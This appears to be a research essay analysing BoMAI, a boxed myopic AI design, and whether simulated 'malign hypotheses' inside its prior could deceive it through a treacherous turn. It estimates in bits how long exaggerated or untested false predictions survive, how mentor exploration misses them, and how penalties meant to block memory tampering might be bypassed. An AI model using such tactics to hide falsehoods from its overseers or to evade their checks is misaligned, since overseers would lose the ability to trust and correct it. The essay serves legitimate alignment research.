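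The malign hypothesis also doesn't become less probable relative to the true one, because both gave the same probability to everything that happened. If it was a thousand times as probable as the true one before these episodes began, it will still be a thousand times as probable after a million of them. Shah thought it was "not implausible" that a model like this would be the leading hypothesis forever, even though its off-policy predictions were arbitrarily bad. Cohen replied that the prior rules out such models if they choose the favoured action for its effects outside the room. That claim depends on the safety proof.

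The beings don't need to know much about A to do this. They have to predict how the operator will respond to B and to anything the mentor might write, but they can assign A a zero without predicting how the operator would respond to it. Shah pointed out that this saves the computation a truthful model would spend on simulating that response.

Earlier trials of A would not necessarily prevent the deception. A world-model's prediction can depend on the whole history, so it can fit the reward of 1 that A earned in episode 40 and still predict a 0 for A in episode 41. The beings can choose when to switch from accurate predictions to false ones.

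### Why the performance guarantee still holds

In symbols, the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove about BoMAI and its mentor is that, with probability 1,

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0

where each V is the expected reward in an episode, given everything that has happened so far, and the limit is taken as the number of episodes grows. In words: choose any margin, however small, and BoMAI will fall short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

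The proof relies on the leading hypothesis's predictions becoming accurate in the long run, both about BoMAI's own plan and about what would happen if the mentor acted instead. It also relies on BoMAI picking the plan with the highest predicted reward, which means the reward it predicts for its own plan is never lower than the reward it predicts for the mentor's. In the example, the predictions of 0.80 for B and 0.60 for the mentor's best text are both accurate, so BoMAI outperforms the mentor, as the theorem requires. The proof doesn't use the reward for A, so the theorem is compatible with any prediction about it.

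The guarantee is a little weaker than the limit on Shah's model, because it compares BoMAI with the mentor's average performance. If the mentor writes the 0.60 text half the time and a 0.40 text the other half, the theorem requires BoMAI to average only 0.50. But if a hypothesis is accurate about both texts, BoMAI won't go that low, because it would see that the 0.60 text was available and send it. The beings' favoured text therefore has to at least match the best text the mentor might write, but they can choose freely among all the texts that do.

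### What a tested falsehood costs

The beings may want a text, C, that the operator would like less than the mentor's best text. Suppose C's true chance of earning a reward of 1 is 0.50. If the beings predict the rewards for both texts truthfully, BoMAI will prefer the mentor's. To get C onto the screen, they have to overstate its reward or understate the reward for the mentor's text, and someone can check either prediction.

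We can measure the cost in bits. A hypothesis that leads another by *n* bits is 2ⁿ times as probable, so a lead of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. How a malign hypothesis might come to have such a lead is a separate question, and here we suppose that it has one over the true world-model. After each outcome, the lead shrinks by

log₂ (probability the true model gave the outcome ÷ probability the malign model gave it)

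If the result is negative, the lead grows.

A blatant falsehood uses up the lead quickly. Suppose the malign hypothesis gives an outcome a probability of 0.01 and the true model gives it 0.99. If the outcome happens, the malign hypothesis loses log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. A 20-bit lead survives three such losses, with the odds in the malign hypothesis's favour falling from about 1,050,000 to 1 to about 10,600 to 1, then 107 to 1, then 1.08 to 1.

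After the third loss, the malign hypothesis is still just ahead, so it controls BoMAI's plan for the whole next episode. The beings can therefore deceive BoMAI a fourth time, although the result will put their hypothesis behind by about 92 to 1. This final deception can be as large as they like, because they don't need the lead afterwards. Even a hypothesis with a lead of a tenth of a bit could make one completely false set of predictions and control BoMAI's text for a whole episode.

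Smaller exaggerations are much cheaper. Suppose the beings predict a 0.70 chance of a 1 for text C, whose true chance is 0.50. Each time the operator enters a 1, their hypothesis gains about 0.49 bits on the true model, because it had thought a 1 more likely. Each time the operator enters a 0, it loses about 0.74 bits. The average loss is

½ log₂ (0.5 ÷ 0.7) + ½ log₂ (0.5 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.126 bits

per trial, so a 20-bit lead lasts for about 159 trials. Luck could easily add or subtract 60. The beings could make it last longer still by exaggerating less. They only have to beat the 0.60 of the mentor's text, and if they predict 0.61 for C the average loss drops to about 0.036 bits.

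The same arithmetic shows how much weight a hypothesis would lose by understating the reward for A if the mentor ever wrote A. Shah's model can predict a reward of zero for A, but this is risky if there is any chance that the mentor will write it. A hypothesis that assigned an event zero probability drops to zero weight once the event occurs, and no later success can restore it. The beings could avoid this by predicting 0.79, which is still low enough to make BoMAI prefer B.

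| False prediction | True chance | Average loss per test | Tests that a 20-bit lead covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for C | 0.50 | 0.126 bits | 159 |
| 0.61 for C | 0.50 | 0.036 bits | 559 |
| 0.79 for A | 0.95 | 0.149 bits | 134 |
| 0.01 for A | 0.95 | 6.0 bits | 3 |
| 0 for A | 0.95 | Everything, as soon as the operator enters a 1 | None |

BoMAI tests an exaggeration about C in every episode in which it sends C, but it never tests the predictions about A, and the mentor may not either. A cautious malign hypothesis could therefore hide falsehoods that are unlikely to be tested and that would reduce its credibility only slightly if they were.

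While BoMAI is sending C, it earns 0.50 on average when the mentor could have earned 0.60. The theorem allows BoMAI to fall short like this in any finite number of episodes. When Wei Dai raised his case of the simulated alien intelligence under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he was similarly told that the theorem allows the aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times, but that their model loses some probability each time, so they must eventually stop. Dai asked how long this would take, and remarked that the answer might be of only academic interest if a single malign episode could lead to disaster.

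Dai's remark is the more important one for the route in which the hypothesis loses probability, since three or four episodes might be all the beings need. The reply he received doesn't cover Shah's model, because it assumes that the aliens' model loses probability whenever they make BoMAI do something strange. In Shah's model, when BoMAI sends B in place of A, it does what the beings want and their hypothesis loses no probability.

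### When the mentor takes over

BoMAI never sends a text that its leading hypothesis ranks below another, so only the mentor can test those predictions. At the start of each episode, the mentor takes over for the whole episode with probability

p = min {1, η × IG}

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose and IG is the *expected information gain*, BoMAI's estimate of how far its beliefs would shift if it watched the mentor for an episode. The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here the probabilities are those of every pair of a world-model and a theory of how the mentor behaves.

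Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. The mentor takes over an episode with probability p, and BoMAI then gains IG on average, so it can expect to learn at least p × IG from each episode. Since p is never more than η × IG, p × IG is at least p² ÷ η. BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, so the expected sum of p² must also be finite.

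For the squares to have a finite sum, p must fall towards zero, but the mentor can keep leading episodes indefinitely. If p were 1/n in episode n, for example, the sum would be finite, and the mentor would lead about 14 of the first million episodes and about 7 more by the billionth.

The bound, though finite, may also be extremely large. The proof bounds the sum of squares by η times BoMAI's initial uncertainty, divided by the prior weights of the true world-model and of the mentor's true behaviour. If the prior gave these two a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, dividing by it would multiply the bound by about 10³⁰¹. This is only an upper limit, so BoMAI could explore far less, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when it will have learned what it needs.

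### What the mentor can expose

The exploration rule prevents a malign hypothesis from misrepresenting the mentor's texts forever. Suppose the hypothesis predicts a low reward for something the mentor often writes, while the true world-model predicts otherwise. Because every hypothesis contributes to the expected information gain, BoMAI expects to learn something by letting the mentor act. The beings cannot switch this off, even when their hypothesis fully controls BoMAI's own plan. Cohen and colleagues prove that as long as the leading hypothesis is wrong about the mentor's episodes by some fixed amount, the probability of exploring stays above some positive number. They have already shown that this probability falls to zero, so the errors must disappear.

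Christiano had made the same point informally. A bad model that disagrees with the intended one about the exploratory episodes will eventually get tested, and one that agrees cannot discourage exploration.

"Eventually" could be a long time, because BoMAI uses its current beliefs to estimate how much it would learn. Suppose it has only two hypotheses, the true one and a malign one with a 20-bit lead, and it already knows that the mentor always writes the same text. The malign hypothesis gives one result of that text a probability of 0.01, while the true one gives it 0.99. BoMAI is almost certain that the malign hypothesis is right, so it expects to gain only about six millionths of a bit from a visit by the mentor. If η is 1, with information measured in bits, the mentor will take over about once in 160,000 episodes.

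Exposure then speeds up. The malign hypothesis will almost certainly lose 6.6 bits on the first visit, which makes the true hypothesis much more credible and another test much more worthwhile. The mentor's chance of taking over rises to about 1 in 1,600, and after a second visit to about 1 in 18. But the malign hypothesis has controlled BoMAI's text for most of the first 160,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent cannot work out how its expected information gain limits its prediction error, so neither BoMAI nor anyone watching can infer from a low probability of exploring that its predictions are good.

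Designers could run these tests earlier. Cohen suggested in the forum discussion that the mentor could lead the first *E* episodes, with *E* as an extra setting. A hypothesis that was wrong about the mentor's usual texts would then lose most of its weight before BoMAI chose any action. Cohen and colleagues also say that people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, though BoMAI would then no longer be guaranteed to keep improving. If the leading hypothesis were malign, dismissing the mentor would also end the only test of that hypothesis's predictions about the mentor's texts. Satisfactory performance would not be a reason to think the test unnecessary, since BoMAI already performs better than the mentor in the example of texts A and B.

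### What the mentor cannot expose

The mentor's visits don't affect Shah's model, because it already predicts them correctly. The malign and true hypotheses disagree sharply about A, where one predicts a 0 and the other a 95% chance of a 1. But expected information gain measures only what BoMAI would learn from watching the mentor, so if the mentor never writes A, this disagreement adds nothing to it. BoMAI's probability of exploring can therefore fall to zero while the largest error in its leading hypothesis remains uncorrected.

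A mentor might write A by chance, but this is unlikely unless A is very short. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁸ texts of 100 characters, and a person would consider writing only a tiny fraction of them. Even if the mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of writing A in each exploratory episode, BoMAI would be unlikely to see it, because exploratory episodes become rare. On the schedule where the mentor leads about 21 of the first billion episodes, the chance that A would appear in any of those 21 is about 1 in 50,000.

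An agent that explored for itself would be more likely to uncover the falsehood, because disagreement among its hypotheses about the result would be reason enough to send A. Cohen had rejected this kind of exploration as unsafe. One commenter thought that BoMAI could safely explore directly, provided it always had an easy way to get full reward. Cohen replied that an agent choosing its own exploratory policies in any reasonable way would try every computable policy until it died, including the policies of every simple artificial general intelligence. A human mentor limits the experiments to things a person would do, and Cohen and colleagues present this as a way to explore safely when some mistakes are permanent.

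The mentor's caution and its blind spot therefore both come from not testing texts that no person would write. Some of those texts are disastrous, and others are better than anything a person could produce.

This is awkward for the design because its inventors hope that BoMAI will far surpass its mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe a BoMAI that learns enough about cancer to propose groundbreaking research, even though its mentor is not particularly good at studying the disease. The mentor would not have written such a proposal, so BoMAI has to judge it and all rival proposals by predictions that no exploratory episode has tested. If the leading hypothesis is malign, the beings can hide any of those rivals and let through the proposal they prefer.

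A more capable mentor would make this harder. If the mentor could write a text with a 0.85 chance of earning a 1, the beings could no longer get B chosen by predicting its chance accurately. They would have to predict at least 0.86 for B, whose true chance is 0.80, and BoMAI would test that prediction every time it sent B. But they would lose only about 0.019 bits per episode on average, so a 20-bit lead would still keep BoMAI sending B for about a thousand episodes.

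## Estimating whether a manipulative hypothesis would become the leading one

A malign hypothesis controls BoMAI's text only while it is the leading hypothesis. If the simulated beings match the data as well as a benign world-model does until they are ready to mislead BoMAI, then which hypothesis leads depends on the lengths of the two programs. BoMAI's prior also penalizes memory use, but most of the debate has been about the usual universal prior, which penalizes only length.

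### What each program has to specify

An honest world-model that simulates our universe needs the laws of physics, a starting state and directions for finding one keyboard in that universe. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, calls these directions "bridge rules", because they connect the physical world to the agent's own observations.

A malign hypothesis has to specify the laws of another universe and a rule that turns one of that universe's features into output. Beings in that universe then have to work out which feature becomes output, decide to copy this particular stream of data, and later make a *treacherous turn*, the point at which a hypothesis that has predicted accurately begins to mislead. Because the beings can arrive at this plan by themselves, the program needs only enough extra bits to account for how unlikely they are to do so. If one civilisation in a thousand would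 make the required choice, singling out such a civilisation takes about 10 bits.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu estimated that specifying a universe with agents in it would take about 16 bytes, with a range from 10 to 1,000. The rules of the Game of Life contain about 4 bytes in the most favourable programming language, and Xu allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads the output. Anyone consulting a universal prior about an important decision would already have at least a megabyte of observations, so Xu concluded that there is ample room to specify a universe whose inhabitants want to influence that decision. These figures suggest that a universe with agents takes few bits to specify. But its inhabitants must reproduce the same megabyte of observations as any competing program, so the comparison doesn't establish which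 program does so in the fewest bits.

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen compared an algorithm that predicts the operator with a program that simulates aliens who decide to run that algorithm and later turn treacherous. The second program does everything the first does and more, which suggests that it would be longer. Wei Dai replied that it could be shorter, because writing out a good prediction algorithm might take more bits than specifying an alien with a reason to invent it. He gave the example of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to go there, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be far longer.

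### Christiano's case for the simulated beings

In 2021, Paul Christiano retold his argument as a story in which the beings inside the hypothesis are our descendants and their physics is a tiny Turing machine, perhaps with 22 internal states. They devote a very small fraction of their resources to influencing the predictor, but their civilisation is so large that this could still mean a billion billion years of work. Christiano thought they would have three advantages over an honest description of the data.

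The first is their choice of output. In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, the contents of a hard disk would be a jumble of cells drifting across the grid, and a rule that read out exactly those cells would need many extra instructions. A civilisation could instead write its message somewhere that takes fewer instructions to read. Christiano suggested the highest-energy events in the universe, patterns of matter the size of stars, or a quadrillion cameras. The civilisation could use many such channels at once, but would never find out whether any of them worked.

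Another advantage is the *anthropic update*, which means reweighting possible data streams by how likely they are to feed someone's important decisions. A camera that guides an important decision is no simpler to describe than any other spot on Earth, so an honest program needs all the bits it takes to single it out. The simulated beings can ignore streams that nobody will act on. If only one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this saves them about 50 bits. Xu counted a related saving, which arises because the universal prior depends on the programming language that defines program length. The beings can concentrate on predictors whose language makes their own universe short. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would qualify, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough. Together these save between 30 and 40 bits.

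Finally, the attempt takes few resources. A civilisation reluctant to spend them this way can leave the decision to chance and go ahead with a probability of 1%. Specifying that it did go ahead then takes only 7 more bits. Christiano added that a smaller reduction in the weight of the malign hypotheses would hardly affect a predictor that averages over its hypotheses. If the malign hypotheses were 1,000 times as probable as the honest ones, they would hold 99.9% of the total weight, and halving their weight would still leave them with 99.8%.

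### Whether the beings can find the output

Cohen argued in a 2021 reply that the beings could not deliberately control their output. He described a Turing machine with several *work tapes*, on which it computes the simulated universe, and an *output tape*, which it can write to but not read. The beings live on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects them, so they can't observe the predictions their universe produces. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, another equally probable machine writes a 0. Cohen concluded that the beings could do little more than make their world develop as they would like outsiders to believe it does.

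Christiano agreed that the inhabitants couldn't know how the output worked, but said they could guess. Suppose the true data so far are 0100, and the inhabitants want the predictor to expect a 1 next, so they try to send 01001. If they have 0 and 1 swapped, the output will be 10110, which fails to match the data at the first digit, and their hypothesis drops out. The output won't be 01000, which would have led the predictor to expect a 0. Wrong guesses therefore reduce the inhabitants' influence without turning it against them. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the weight of malign and honest hypotheses alike.

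Cohen then tried to show that the weight lost this way would be enormous. Suppose the inhabitants know everything about their universe's machine except its 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, and intelligence wouldn't help the inhabitants guess the right one, so guessing would reduce the weight by about 127 bits. Christiano answered that the calculation was correct but didn't count against his argument. Most of these rules produce garbage, and the inhabitants can ignore them. A rule that happens to read an Earth camera is also just one of the possibilities, and the inhabitants only need to control some rule more probable than that one.

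I think Christiano has the better of this part of the exchange.

His answer works when the rival is an honest program that describes our universe and then has to locate the camera, because that program also needs an awkward output rule. It works less well against a rival Cohen proposed, which needs no civilisation.

BoMAI also differs from the machine in Cohen's argument because its world-models take BoMAI's actions as input. Those actions depend on what the operator has actually typed, so simulated agents who could detect them would have some evidence about the world they were trying to predict. Cohen mentioned such an input channel in 2019. It would help the simulated agents, but a program would need extra bits to specify where in their universe the actions arrive.

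### The estimates in bits

Cohen's rival program performs the anthropic update directly. It samples data streams as the universal prior does, but keeps only those that matter to important decisions. He argued that if the simulated beings gain so much from this update, a short program could make the same gain without any beings who might later turn treacherous. Both this program and the one that simulates the beings still have to pick our data out of the important streams, but this takes the same number of bits in each, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison therefore depends on whether it takes fewer bits to specify "a stream that matters to someone's decisions" directly or by way of a civilisation that chooses to output one.

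Christiano agreed that this was the right comparison and thought the civilisation would win easily. Cohen then estimated each part, giving 50% confidence intervals for what his estimate would be if he thought about it alone for an hour and wrote up his reasoning.

| What the program has to pay for | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not begun its output by then | 18 | 10–30 |
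| The beings guess well about an output they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to output the streams that matter to decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the malign hypothesis** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | 18–100 |

The direct program leads by 66 bits on the first set of figures. Cohen lowered the third row after Christiano asked what it meant, which reduces the lead to 51 bits, or odds of about two quadrillion to one. The ranges are wide enough to reverse this lead, since the low ends of the five malign rows now add up to 44 bits and the top of the range for the direct program is 100. But Cohen described the ranges as fairly correlated, so a low figure for the malign rows probably goes with a low figure for the direct program.

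If the anthropic update saves 50 bits, the direct program is 20 bits ahead of an ordinary description of the room, and the malign hypothesis is 31 bits behind it. Christiano would expect a much larger saving, because he thought the beings only needed bits to choose among the predictions they wanted to influence, which takes far fewer bits than describing a particular camera from scratch.

Christiano objected to the first three rows together. The direct program searches possible worlds for important decisions, so he thought it should be compared with a program that searches possible worlds for patterns a civilisation has engineered to be found. Because that program looks for the beings' signals, they don't need to guess how one particular machine produces its output. He thought it extremely likely that the easiest pattern to engineer would be simpler to specify than an important decision.

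He also questioned the last two malign rows. Their 20 bits imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence a universal prior. He called this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He saw no reason to separate the rows, since beings who wanted influence would presumably do both. Cohen had separated them because some civilisations might copy the data merely to survive, believing that someone would stop simulating them if they made a mistake. Cohen's 5 bits for the treacherous turn imply that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output do so merely to survive. Christiano added that a program searching for deliberate signals could largely skip the fourth row, because most of the signals it found would come from beings who already wanted influence.

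Cohen agreed that searching for signals would save many bits, but pointed out that the program would also have to combine many signals, settle conflicts between them and translate physical marks into digits. He thought, preliminarily, that the number of bits needed to search for signals would be within 8 to 15 of the number needed to search for important decisions. He asked Christiano why the signals should be so much simpler, and the exchange ended there.

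That concession matters more than the totals in the table. If the search for signals takes within 15 bits of the direct program's 30, it takes between 15 and 45. Adding 5 bits for the treacherous turn and nothing for the fourth row brings the malign hypothesis to between 20 and 50 bits, so it could be anywhere from 10 bits ahead of the direct program to 20 bits behind. If the fourth row still counts in full, the malign hypothesis trails by 5 to 35 bits. The 51-bit lead that Cohen gives the direct program therefore depends on the beings having to guess, and Christiano's search program removes most of the guessing.

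Christiano assigned "significant probability" to malign hypotheses outweighing the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He was commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about a learner that asks a human for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree. In 2019, Cohen was less confident than his later table suggests. He put the chance that simulated beings would dominate BoMAI's original prior at about one in five, and conceded that this was too high for a safety argument. The authors later replaced that prior.

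### What the box changes

Sealing the agent in a room may make it a less valuable target. Suppose a boxed agent is worth a hundredth as much to the simulated beings as an unboxed one, and that they copy each agent's data in proportion to that agent's value. They will then copy the boxed agent's data a hundredth as often, and the malign hypothesis loses about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100).

The box would change which hypothesis leads only if the malign one would otherwise lead by less than 6.6 bits. If Cohen's 51 bits are right, the malign hypothesis is already behind without the box. If Christiano's 100 bits are right, it still leads by more than 93 bits with the box. The box could matter under the narrower estimates that follow from Christiano's search program, where the malign hypothesis leads by at most 10 bits.

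The beings may also have better ways to divide their effort. Christiano expected them to target essentially every universe, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose they give a target weight *w* and the honest hypotheses about it have weight *r*. If the target averages over its hypotheses, the beings' share of its predictions is *w* ÷ (*w* + *r*). Once that share reaches 99%, more effort there gains them almost nothing, and they would do better to turn to a less valuable target. When *w* is much larger than *r* for every target, the best division is in proportion to the square root of each target's value. A target worth a hundredth as much then gets a tenth of the effort, and the discount falls to 3.3 bits.

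BoMAI is an even clearer case because it plans with its leading hypothesis alone. The beings gain nothing from more weight than they need to come first. If they could predict how much they needed, they would put just that much into each target, and the boxed agent would get no discount unless they ran out of weight.

Cohen noted that a civilisation that copies only a few streams probably won't copy ours, but that different civilisations would choose different targets. Even if most preferred richer targets to a boxed agent, some might still choose our world. If 1% did, a hypothesis containing one of them would need about 7 extra bits to single out such a civilisation. Boxing can therefore discourage most civilisations and still leave a malign hypothesis only slightly more complex than before.

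### One leading hypothesis or many

Cohen thought BoMAI was also protected because malign hypotheses couldn't combine their weight. He was willing to bet that simulated beings with a tenth, or even a fiftieth, of the total weight could take over our world if the agent averaged over its hypotheses. But if an agent uses only its most probable hypothesis, he argued, the others have no influence. Suppose an honest hypothesis has 30% of the weight and 70 malign ones have 1% each. An agent that averages would take 70% of its prediction from the malign hypotheses, while BoMAI would plan with the honest one.

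BoMAI's rule can also give a malign hypothesis complete control when honest ones hold most of the weight, as when one malign hypothesis has 30% and 70 honest ones have 1% each. Christiano had a related reason to doubt that the rule helped. Some program always happens to be slightly more compressible than the rest, so choosing the leading hypothesis may be much like drawing one at random. If malign hypotheses hold most of the weight, and each has about as much as a typical honest one, the leader will probably be malign. Cohen said he hadn't realised that Christiano thought a single malign hypothesis might plausibly have the largest share, and he wasn't willing to stake anything on his own intuition.

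Malign hypotheses may also be able to combine inside a single program. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes an argument by Dai in which a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of the predictor's world. Dai assumes that the civilisation's world and the predictor's have the same laws of physics but different starting states. An honest program needs the laws, the starting state of the predictor's world and a pointer to the predictor, while a malign program needs the laws, the starting state of the civilisation's world and a pointer to one of its simulations. Dai argues that these programs should be about equally long, so each simulation carries roughly as much weight as the real world.

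For an agent that averages over hypotheses, a trillion such hypotheses have a combined advantage of about 40 bits. BoMAI would count each one separately, so on Cohen's reasoning the advantage disappears. But world-models can involve chance, and a program that picks one of the simulations at random doesn't need the 40 bits that specify which one. It also loses no accuracy, as long as all the simulations reproduce the data so far. A single world-model can therefore have the weight that Cohen expected to be spread across many. Unrelated civilisations would find it harder to combine this way, although Christiano's program that searches for signals would have much the same effect.

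An agent that uses only the leading hypothesis can also make more mistakes than one that averages over hypotheses. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen explained that the averaging agent's error bound grows with log(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight, while the other agent's bound grows with 1/w. If w is one in a million, the averaging agent's bound is about 20 bits in total. For the other agent, nearly a million hypotheses could start ahead of the true one, and each could take the lead, cause one mistake and lose the lead to the next.

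Cohen considered that sequence preposterous as a description of the real world, because ordinary data would eliminate most wrong hypotheses in large groups. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the hypotheses ahead of the true one to have predicted something else. After this, he thought the important quantity was the ratio of the correct model's weight to that of the treacherous models, which he and Christiano had been trying to estimate.

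BoMAI also can't rely on rival civilisations to cancel each other out. If a hundred of them want different things from an agent that averages over its hypotheses, their influences may largely offset one another. Xu replied that they could agree to act with a probability of 1% each, so that usually only one or two would try. They wouldn't need such an agreement with BoMAI, because it uses only the leading hypothesis.

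### Whether the beings could compute what they need

The forum writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty. No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt. Beings inside a program therefore can't calculate it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could study people who use a computable approximation, but then they might be reasoning about the approximation while influencing the exact prior.

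A simulation large enough to settle the question would have to simulate itself. Suppose the beings simulate a world in which someone weighs many hypotheses, including the program that contains the beings. The simulation then has to include a copy of their universe, which includes another copy of the simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because it also has to compute irrelevant galaxies. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads the beings' output, that moment is already in their past. Nostalgebraist added that people choosing a method for practical use would favour hypotheses that run quickly, and a program that simulates an entire civilisation is among the slowest.

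Defenders answered that influencing a selection is often easier than carrying it out. One commenter imagined ten experts competing to advise a government. An expert can guess what signals the government will trust and what weaknesses the other experts have without building a second government and hiring nine more experts. A chess program makes good choices even if it assumes that moves far ahead will be random. The beings might similarly reason about what kinds of predictors exist and what goals they tend to have, without simulating them exactly.

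Nostalgebraist replied that this assumes small errors have small effects, which isn't true in some physical systems. A thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing changes the flow around the whole wing, and a model that leaves out the layer because it is thin gets the main result wrong. Small errors may also have large effects when beings approximate a predictor that approximates them. Another commenter thought that any message sent through such a loop might come out as random noise, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. A third pointed out that many games have more informative solutions. If a loop has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes but only two are stable, finding the stable ones conveys 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion produced a formal model that would settle which case applies.

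The objection applies differently to the ideal BoMAI and to any version people could build. A buildable version is computable, so beings with a much larger computer could study it closely. But it could run only hypotheses that fit on its own hardware, and a universe containing a larger computer would not fit. One commenter concluded that a program containing such a universe would get exactly zero weight in any approximation people could run. The ideal BoMAI can run these universes, but anyone inside them would find it harder to predict.

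Kosoy thinks the problem doesn't depend on the uncomputable ideal. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she traced it to three features that a practical system might share. The agent prefers simple explanations, it is clever enough to work out what kinds of civilisations simple universes produce, and its hypotheses are about its own observations. Such an agent has to explain why it receives these particular observations. "Someone is simulating this agent because its decisions matter" is a short explanation, while an honest physical theory needs long bridge rules to connect the physics to what the agent observes. BoMAI's world-models have the third feature by definition. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reaches a similar view, arguing that the universal prior doesn't assume it is running on a computer and so gives low probability to something we would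 take for granted.

Commenters under that post discussed a computable substitute that weighs every program up to a fixed length and running time. Its proponent noted that the usual guarantee still holds, because the substitute's total error stays below the number of bits in any efficient program that predicts well. A critic answered that the time limit would exclude a simulation of our own universe, so the search might settle on a smaller learning program with goals of its own. Such a program could predict well for an arbitrarily long time and then make one false prediction when it mattered. The bound on total error doesn't rule this out, since a single serious mistake can fit within it. The critic offered to pay about $400 for a post explaining why this couldn't happen.

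### Whether they would have a reason to try

Christiano expected many people to raise a different objection, based on decision theory. In his 2021 story, nobody runs the simulated universe. Someone in another world reasons about what the universal prior contains and acts on the conclusion, so the beings' choice causes nothing outside their universe. They have a reason to act only if they think the outsider reasons correctly about beings like them, so that the outsider's conclusion matches their choice. Christiano said that if few civilisations think this way, the malign hypotheses lose weight accordingly, and if none do, the argument fails. If one civilisation in a thousand did, the loss would be about 10 bits.

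He also described a case in which ordinary causal reasons would be enough. If the outsider simulates the early history of some civilisations to see what they commit themselves to, a civilisation that makes the commitment causally affects the result. The ideal BoMAI resembles this case because it has to run its world-models, or do something equivalent, to rank and use them as Cohen and colleagues specify. The beings' output would therefore have a causal effect on BoMAI's text, and they wouldn't need an unusual decision theory to care about it. If a practical system used shortcuts to reason about its hypotheses, it would again be unclear whether they needed one.

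Nostalgebraist thought that the beings' own interests might stop them from manipulating the prior. If every civilisation is somewhere among the computable universes and uses something like the universal prior to find out where, each is both a possible manipulator and a possible victim. All would do better if none interfered, and beings who expect others to reason as they do could choose to hold back. The prior would then be safe to trust. Xu had described a different peaceful outcome, in which everyone distrusts the prior and so nobody uses it, leaving nobody to manipulate.

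Both outcomes are fragile. The fewer civilisations interfere, the more influence each remaining one can gain, and the argument requires only one that is simple enough and interested enough. Building BoMAI would also disrupt the balance by adding a target that uses its hypotheses without checking who might be behind them.

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one person suggested that an agent's decision theory could protect it. The agent could refuse to do what simulators want, because they would simulate it only if they expected it to give in. Another commenter replied that the agent needs a model of its situation before it can reason about threats, and the malign hypothesis supplies that model. The agent may see no threat, only a prediction that most of its available actions will turn out badly. BoMAI couldn't use this defence in any case, because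 it treats the leading hypothesis as true.

The post's author still thought the argument relied on demanding assumptions about the simulated beings. Their universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and contain enough computing power for the simulations, and its inhabitants have to care about worlds they will never visit. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations that they cannot fully simulate. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypotheses that predicted interference then, although Dai pointed out that the civilisation can keep starting new simulations that match everything observed so far. The author found no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

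## Checking the safety theorem against manipulative hypotheses

Michael Cohen and colleagues use the memory penalty in BoMAI's prior to prove that the leading hypothesis will eventually be benign. Cohen relied on an assumption in this proof when he replied to Rohin Shah's model of off-policy steering. Whether he was right depends on the proof's definition of "benign" and on how the penalty applies to simulated beings who plan ahead.

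### A hypothesis that evidence may never remove

The penalty exists because of the memory model, the world-model in which reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator enters. The two numbers differ only if somebody tampers with the computer.

Suppose the operator would enter 0.4 for a certain text, but the text would also lead the operator to leave and start a process that ended with the memory cell reading 1. The honest model predicts a reward of 0.4 for this text, and the memory model predicts 1. If BoMAI were using the memory model, it would send the text. It would still be myopic, but it would have a reason to influence the outside world, because under its model this episode's reward would depend on events there.

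The evidence cannot distinguish the two models unless BoMAI sends a text of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues need a prior that favours the honest one.

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano doubted that the design needed a special prior for this. His argument that a bad model can make only finitely many false on-policy predictions also applies to memory tampering, so a theorem about the long run could ignore it. Christiano's approach would remove the memory model by trial and error with unsafe actions. Cohen replied that he had wanted a result that didn't depend on such actions, with a proof that off-policy predictions become benign "without ever being tested".

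Christiano was not convinced that the proof met this standard. He thought many things similar to memory could cause problems, and that the theorem avoided them only because it was also about the limit.

### The first remedy was a penalty on time

The version of BoMAI that Cohen posted in March 2019 penalised computing time. The prior multiplied a world-model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of computation the model could use in an episode. Cohen expected the memory model to be slower than the honest model because only the memory model has to simulate what happens after the operator leaves. This version also included an amnesia-inducing antechamber, which the later versions dropped.

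Christiano found a way around the penalty, which applied to the Turing machine that made the predictions but not to the program that wrote that machine's description. That program could do the slow computation in advance.

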